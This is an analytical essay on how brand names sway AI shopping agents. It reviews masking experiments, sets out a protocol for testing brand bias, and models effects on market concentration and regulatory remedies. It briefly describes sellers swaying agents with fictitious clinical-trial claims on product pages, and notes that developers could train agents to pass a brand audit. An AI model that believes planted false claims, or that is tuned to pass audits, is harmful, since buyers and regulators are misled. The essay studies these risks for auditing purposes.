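Suppose a brand name adds 1 point to a product's score in two models, and each 1% increase in price lowers the score by 0.1 points in one model and 0.02 in the other. The name is then worth a 10% price increase in the first model and a 50% increase in the second, even though it adds the same number of points in both. Real models differ at least as much in their sensitivity to price. When two products without marketing claims differed only in price, by 10%, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one in 1% of trials and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it in 44%. Nova Micro also kept choosing products with strong popularity claims at more than double the price, which reflects its indifference to price more than the effect of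 the claims.

A test without brand names should measure price sensitivity alongside every price-equivalent. Price sensitivity may depend on what else is on the page, so a figure from another experiment may not apply. For GPT-4o, each 1% increase in price took away about 1.1 points without any claim, but only about 0.3 with a strong popularity claim. This is a problem for converting a name's effect in ACES into a discount, because the conversion assumes that the name doesn't change price sensitivity.

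Exact percentages are unreliable. One popularity claim had an overall price-equivalent of 12.9%, but individual product pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%, and rewording the question moved some estimates by up to about 8 points. For brands, the test should include discounts as well as premiums, because a name can hurt a product. Prices should also stay within the range the brand really charges, because a model may have learned what is normal for that brand, and an Anker cable at twice its usual price could look suspicious.

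### Whether a brand prior is an error

Monaco and colleagues define fairness as equal rank for equal content, so they treat any brand effect as an error. A company that is new to the model can't improve the model's prior about it by improving its product. What the model learned about an older company may be out of date, and some of it may come from advertising rather than buyers' experience.

A product page leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. It may list a two-year warranty without showing whether the company honours it, or give a battery's capacity without showing how much remains after 500 charges. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. A model that learned this in training can choose better with the name than without it, so the masked choice is not necessarily the right one.

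The prior can also protect a buyer from false claims on the page. A model with a stronger prior would have been harder to fool with Chu and Hou's fictitious clinical trial. But the seller also supplies the brand name. Monaco and colleagues note that putting a known brand on a page works, and that doing so without permission is impersonation. If an agent trusts brand names without checking who is using them, fraudsters have a reason to copy those names.

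The priors don't simply follow fame, either. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* found that models favoured expensive cordless drill brands such as DeWalt and Milwaukee over mass-market ones such as Black+Decker and Craftsman. For hiking jackets, they favoured Patagonia and Arc'teryx over Eddie Bauer and L.L.Bean. This could reflect useful knowledge about quality, or a preference for premium brands that is unhelpful to someone who rarely uses a drill.

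One way to tell evidence from favouritism is to change how much other evidence the page gives. A sensible shopper would rely less on a brand's reputation as reviews of the product accumulate. If the reputation is worth *k* reviews and the page shows *n*, a simple estimate of the product's true rating is

estimated rating = (n × page rating + k × rating expected from the name) / (n + k)

Suppose both pages show 4.5 stars, the shopper expects 4.5 from the known brand and 4.0 from an unknown one, and *k* is 50. With 10 reviews on each page, the estimates are 4.50 and 4.08, so the name adds 0.42 stars. With 5,000 reviews each, it adds only 0.005. If a model's brand effect stays the same size as the number of reviews rises, uncertainty about customer satisfaction can't explain it. The experimenter would need to measure the effect in money, because in an exact tie even 0.005 stars could decide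 every choice.

Chu and Hou's standard skincare listing had 5,000 reviews, and Claude still usually chose the known brand over a slightly higher-rated unknown one. Average satisfaction is a weak justification for that choice, but customers often write reviews soon after a purchase, so even thousands of reviews may reveal little about durability or rare safety problems. Stating the same independent test results and warranty terms on both product pages would show how much of the remaining brand effect comes from concerns about durability and safety.

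The most direct test of whether brand names improve an agent's choices would use outcomes the model can't see, such as return rates or new laboratory results. If choices made with real names led to fewer returns than masked choices at the same price, the model's prior about brands would be useful evidence, at least for those products, whereas more returns would suggest the prior was an error. None of these experiments measured such outcomes, so they show that names change choices but not whether the changes help the buyer.

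### A protocol for a masking experiment

1. Decide which effect to measure, such as familiarity or popularity, because this determines which names the test needs.

2. Choose many products, and treat the product or shopping question as the unit of analysis. Monaco and colleagues' 24 questions gave a margin of about 0.23 positions on either side of their main result, and halving it would take about 96 questions.

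3. Turn each page into a template with a placeholder for every brand, product, technology and seller name. Include titles, links, metadata and pictures, and build all the arms from the same template.

4. Prepare the true brand, a famous rival, an obscure real rival and several invented names. Where possible, include a real company founded after the models' training ended.

5. Test the mask on every model. Ask which brand each masked page belongs to, and check the invented names against one another on identical products.

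6. Run one arm with real names on all the pages, one with invented names on all of them, and one with the real names swapped. Add mixed lists to measure the unknown-name penalty, and let the model choose nothing.

7. Put every product in every position equally often, and alternate between the arms so that a change in the service affects them all.

8. Vary the differences in quality and price, starting from an exact tie. Find the premium at which the model abandons the known name, and measure its price sensitivity without brand names.

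9. Repeat the test with the same warranty, returns policy and independent test results on every page, and with different numbers of reviews. Compare the choices with return rates or later test results if they are available.

10. Report the effect for each model and position, with its uncertainty across products. Give the choice rates as well as the price-equivalent, and say when a model never switched within the range of prices.

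11. Repeat the experiment with web search on. Record the agent's queries, the pages it finds and the products it buys, then remove brand names from its first query in half the runs to see whether the final choice changes.

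## What the results imply for market concentration

Competition authorities worry about market concentration, the extent to which a few sellers account for most sales. Concentration results from many choices combined, but masking experiments measure individual choices, and none of them measured real sales. Any conclusion about concentration therefore needs other evidence and some assumptions.

### How a small preference could become a large share

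An agent that buys one product must pick a single winner, even when several options are nearly equal. A page of search results also shows the runners-up, and some shoppers choose them. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argues that search engines still show less popular brands on later pages, while an AI model may leave them out. Two of its co-authors work at Jellyfish, a marketing agency that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Chu and Hou's trials support the basic point, since the known brand won every exact tie, but Chu and Hou didn't test how sales would differ if a person chose from a list.

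Many buyers may also rely on the same model. If 1,000 people choose among five equally good moisturisers, their different tastes spread the sales across brands, but if one model chooses for all of them and always breaks the tie the same way, one brand makes all 1,000 sales. In its July 2026 opinion *AI agents*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the AI agents market. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* traces this figure to Sensor Tower's worldwide data for May 2026. The figure covers all AI agents, not only those that shop, and each company offers several models that may choose differently.

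More sales should also bring more reviews, and agents clearly respond to reviews. In ACES, Besbes and colleagues estimate that a seller with twice as many reviews could charge between 17% and 37% more without losing sales, depending on the model. Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of how far a lead might grow. Suppose two products differ only in name, and the better-known name makes an agent choose its product *K* times as often when both have the same number of reviews. If agents make all the purchases and buyers of both products are equally likely to write reviews, the ratio of the two review counts will gradually approach the ratio of sales, *R*. The extra reviews multiply the known brand's advantage by *R* to the power *b*, where *b* is the coefficient on reviews in the ACES model. The market therefore settles where

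R = K × R^b, which gives R = K^(1 / (1 − b))

The coefficient *b* is 0.415 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.501 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.739 for GPT-4.1. A name that initially sells 1.5 times as much as its rival would end up selling 2.0, 2.3 and 4.7 times as much, respectively. Because *b* is below 1 for all three models, the lead eventually stops growing and the rival survives. The effect of reviews on choices is measured, but the loop is conjecture because nobody has observed it in a real shop.

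A second loop would run through training, because people write more about products that sell well and later models learn from that text. This is even more speculative, because none of the studies followed a brand from one generation of models to the next. More text might not bring more recommendations, since the models in Parikh's study often recommended a different brand from the one they named.

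### Measuring concentration with an index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares in per cent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and five equal sellers score 2,000 (5 × 20²). Squaring gives large sellers more weight, so the index rises when sales move from a small seller to a larger one.

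Suppose a hypothetical market has five sellers, one of them a known brand. AI agents face a tie in 30% of their choices, and the known brand wins every tie. The five sellers share the other 70% equally. The known brand then makes 44% of agent sales (30 + 0.7 × 20), and each rival makes 14%. If agents handle only a quarter of all sales and human shoppers still buy equally from all five sellers, the effect on the whole market is much smaller.

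| Sales counted | Known brand | Each of four rivals | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brand effect | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Agent sales only | 44% | 14% | 2,720 |
| All sales, a quarter through agents | 26% | 18.5% | 2,045 |

The index rises so little because the effect is squared. If *x* is the share of all sales that the known brand wins through ties, then

index = (20 + 80x)² + 4 × (20 − 20x)² = 2,000 + 8,000x²

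Here *x* is 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.075. Doubling either the agents' share of sales or the frequency of ties would quadruple the rise, from 45 points to 180. Even with the index at 2,045, the known brand sells 30% more than before and each rival sells 7.5% less. That loss could be enough to make a small company unprofitable. The index also wouldn't reflect a company that never entered the market because it expected to lose every tie.

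The rise is also small because the sellers start out equal. If the known brand already has 40% of the market and four rivals have 15% each, the index starts at 2,500 and rises to about 2,750 with the same ties and the same share of agent sales. If the model favours one of the smaller brands instead, as Parikh's models favoured Brooks over Nike, the index falls to about 2,400. A brand effect increases concentration only if it favours sellers that are already large, or makes a smaller one large enough to raise the index.

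For now, agents probably account for too few sales to change the index much. The Autorité estimates that AI agents account for less than 5% of traffic to online shops, and says this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. With a 5% share and the same ties, the index in the first example would rise by less than 2 points. Agents' share of sales may differ from their share of traffic, however. *Frontiers*, a study of visits from ChatGPT to online shops, found low volumes and modest revenue per visit. More recent Adobe figures, reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, show that visitors from AI assistants brought American retailers 53% more revenue per visit than other visitors in July 2026. A year earlier, other visitors had brought in more than twice as much per visit as those from AI assistants.

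### Market shares in the ACES shop

Besbes and colleagues use the share of trials in which an agent chooses a product as a stand-in for the market share the product would have if agents did all the buying. When they shuffled the positions of eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Among staplers, the agents never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow products.

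Eight equally popular watches would give an index of 1,250. With one watch at 45%, the index is at least 2,460, even if the other seven share the rest equally. The index would be higher if calculated by company instead of by product, because the test included more than one Fitbit.

These figures may overstate the concentration that real customers would produce. The agents had little reason to vary their choices because they had no particular buyer to shop for. Buyers who asked for a small stapler or a watch for swimming would probably spread their purchases across more products. Besbes and colleagues did not compare the agents with human shoppers, who might also ignore some of the staplers. The shares also reflect the whole listing, not only the brand.

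### What happens when every rival makes the same claim

Chu and Hou's third experiment tests whether marketing can weaken a known brand's dominance in a market. The model again chose from ten products with identical specifications, but this time the descriptions of zero, one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands included the standard authority claim, with its fictitious clinical trial. The real brand's description was always neutral.

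The table shows how often the models recommended the real brand. The last column gives the lowest index that fits the overall figures, assuming the brands making the claim share the other recommendations equally.

| Invented brands making the claim | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 6,820 |
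| 3 | 55.0% | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 3,700 |
| 6 | 75.4% | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 5,790 |
| 9 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 8,800 |

When one rival made the claim, it took most of the known brand's recommendations and became the new dominant seller. The market was least concentrated when three rivals made the claim. When all nine did, the known brand regained almost all of its lost recommendations.

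The recovery is surprising. If each product had a fixed score, as in the ACES model, the known brand would lose more recommendations with every additional rival that had a strong claim. Its share would fall from 19.8% with one such rival to about 3% with nine. Instead it rose, so a claim's effect on the models must have depended partly on how unusual it was in the list. This result may depend on the wording, because the experiment used the same template for every claim, and nine nearly identical clinical trials may look like standard advertising or raise suspicion. Nine companies with different, genuine evidence might keep more of their advantage.

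The results look more like an arms race, in which an early advantage disappears as rivals catch up, than the prisoner's dilemma Chu and Hou describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player benefits from an action that leaves everyone worse off if all of them take it. Each invented brand does have a strong reason to make the claim. In 1,414 trials where some invented brands made the claim and others didn't, the models never recommended one that didn't. But the invented brands together received 6.2% of recommendations when they all made the claim, compared with none when no invented brand did. They were therefore slightly better off when they all made it, unless making the claim costs more than those few sales are worth.

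It is also unrealistic for the known brand to make no such claim. ChatGPT already mentioned dermatologists when it recommended CeraVe, and if a known company can truthfully make the same claim as a newcomer, the newcomer's advantage from it may be small even at the start.

### Evidence that agents spread their choices

Different models may favour different products. In November 2026, Search Engine Journal published one author's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. He searched for six types of product in the catalogue of Shopify, which runs online shops for many sellers, and gave all three models the same 20 results for each search. Each model chose 50 times per search, and no product was the most frequent choice of all three models in any search.

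Each model was much more consistent with itself. On average, Sonnet chose its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 89% and Haiku 67%. For water bottles, Haiku chose the brand nobl in 90% of trials and Sonnet in 78%, while Opus always chose Owala. If the three models had equal numbers of buyers, nobl would make 56% of the sales and Owala at least 33%. Disagreement among three models reduces concentration, but it doesn't restore the variety of thousands of separate shoppers. The index would be at least 4,250, compared with 10,000 for Opus alone and 500 for 20 equal sellers.

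The models also agreed more about brands than about products. For coffee, backpacks and earbuds, they favoured different products from the same brand. But the test didn't mask brand names, so it can't show whether the brand caused any of the choices. Reviews mattered to Haiku and Sonnet, which gave about half their choices to the product with the most reviews. Both often cited the nobl bottle's 447,221 reviews, although nobl's own page showed 6,537. If a shop's catalogue can show an inflated review count, the extra sales may go to a company that hasn't earned them.

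Figures from the agency Jellyfish point to much wider variety. According to the trade publication etailment, which took them from another trade site, AI assistants' fashion recommendations in the United States covered 120 brands, and none had more than 7%. Even without the other 119 shares, we know the index can't exceed 700, because each brand's squared share is at most 7 times its share, and the shares add up to 100.

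But a low overall figure can hide concentration within each type of product. If shoppers asked for 20 types of product equally often, and a different brand received every recommendation for each type, each brand would have 5% of the total, but someone shopping for jeans would see only one brand. Jellyfish also counts recommendations rather than purchases, and a brand that assistants often mention may win few purchases. The delivery software company Parcel Perform, in an article for the retail association IMRG, reports that one major AI engine named H&M in fewer than 7% of its answers about fashion in the UK. Both companies sell services to retailers, and neither figure separates the effect of a brand's fame from the effects of price, style or availability. In Monaco and colleagues' audit, popular brands still received more mentions than less popular ones.

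Retail may become more concentrated even if brands don't. When Jellyfish asked about toys, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping recommended 177 brands, but Digiday reports that nearly all the products came from Amazon's own shop. ChatGPT used 24 retailers for the same request and Google's AI Mode used 37. A toymaker could therefore remain visible in Alexa while becoming more dependent on Amazon.

### Competition authorities and economists

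AI shopping agents could either weaken or protect established companies. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note by the organisation's staff, says AI will probably make it easier for buyers to find and compare products. Agents could also help people overcome the habit of returning to the same supplier. However, the note warns that biased rankings could send demand to particular suppliers and strengthen established ones. A brand prior could be one such bias. The note doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

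The Autorité focuses on companies that control agents, warning that they could favour their own services or use advertising and partnerships to influence recommendations. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has similar concerns. *AI and Consumer Markets*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists agents that steer people towards products that benefit the company behind the agent, and large technology companies that shut out rival agents. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) reports that the CMA's March 2026 guidance applies consumer law to an agent's conduct just as it does to a person's.

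These concerns mostly involve a company's commercial interests. A brand prior can arise even if the developer earns nothing when its model chooses CeraVe and doesn't know that the preference exists. Rules against companies favouring their own products would therefore miss most brand priors, though they could still apply to a retailer whose agent favours the retailer's own brand.

Economic theory gives little help so far. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) says that researchers have barely applied established ideas about dominance and market entry to AI agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models how AI can extend competition beyond the products one platform sells. In the simulations of *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), six sellers compete to be chosen by a single agent that represents all the buyers. Using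 a single agent leaves out the differences between models seen in the Shopify test, so the simulations may overstate how much one model's preference affects a market.

### Would the proposed remedies help?

One possible remedy is for an auditor to run a masking experiment on a shopping agent before its release and publish how often the brand name changed the agent's choice. Besbes and colleagues already propose public dashboards that show how each model responds to position, price, ratings and badges, and these could also show the brand effect. In France, the Autorité wants PEReN, a government centre for digital expertise, to do more technical analysis of agents, including pilot projects. A masked audit would suit such a project.

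The audit should test the finished agent as well as the underlying model, because companies add their own private instructions. It should use new products each time so that developers can't train the agent to pass. It should also be repeated after every major update, because an update can shift the agent's choices, as the new Gemini version did in ACES. Some tests should let the agent search for products itself, since a brand prior can affect that step too.

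Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. A brand effect may partly reflect useful knowledge, so a legal limit of, say, 5 percentage points would have no clear justification yet. Publishing the results would still help buyers and sellers, and regulators could look more closely at agents whose brand effect stays large when the product pages state the same warranty and independent test results.

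An audit also puts most of the cost on the developer. The OECD warns that stricter product safety duties for online marketplaces and traders can burden small firms more than large ones. Similarly, a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model might struggle to pay for a full audit, but it could reuse the model developer's results and test only what it had changed.

Chu and Hou suggest checking the authority claims in product descriptions. This would protect buyers from fictitious clinical trials, but in their experiment it would also restore the known brand's monopoly, because only a fictitious trial helped an invented brand win. Sellers would also need to prove genuine claims, which is easier for a company that can already afford clinical research. Claim checks are worthwhile for honesty, but they could make concentration worse unless small companies can afford to have their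 products tested.

The Autorité wants to make it easier for people to move their data and switch between agents. Switching would reduce concentration only if the agents favour different brands. The Shopify test suggests that they might, but Parikh found that 102 models often picked the same brands.

Chu and Hou also propose rules that keep some products visible even if their sellers haven't optimised the descriptions for AI. An agent that makes only one purchase could apply a simple version by choosing at random among tied products. In the example with five sellers, this would return the index to 2,000, but buyers would lose any useful information that a brand's reputation adds. The agent could instead show the tied products and let the buyer decide. That might not help unknown brands much, since people may also prefer a familiar label, as Hoyer and Brown's peanut butter tasters did.
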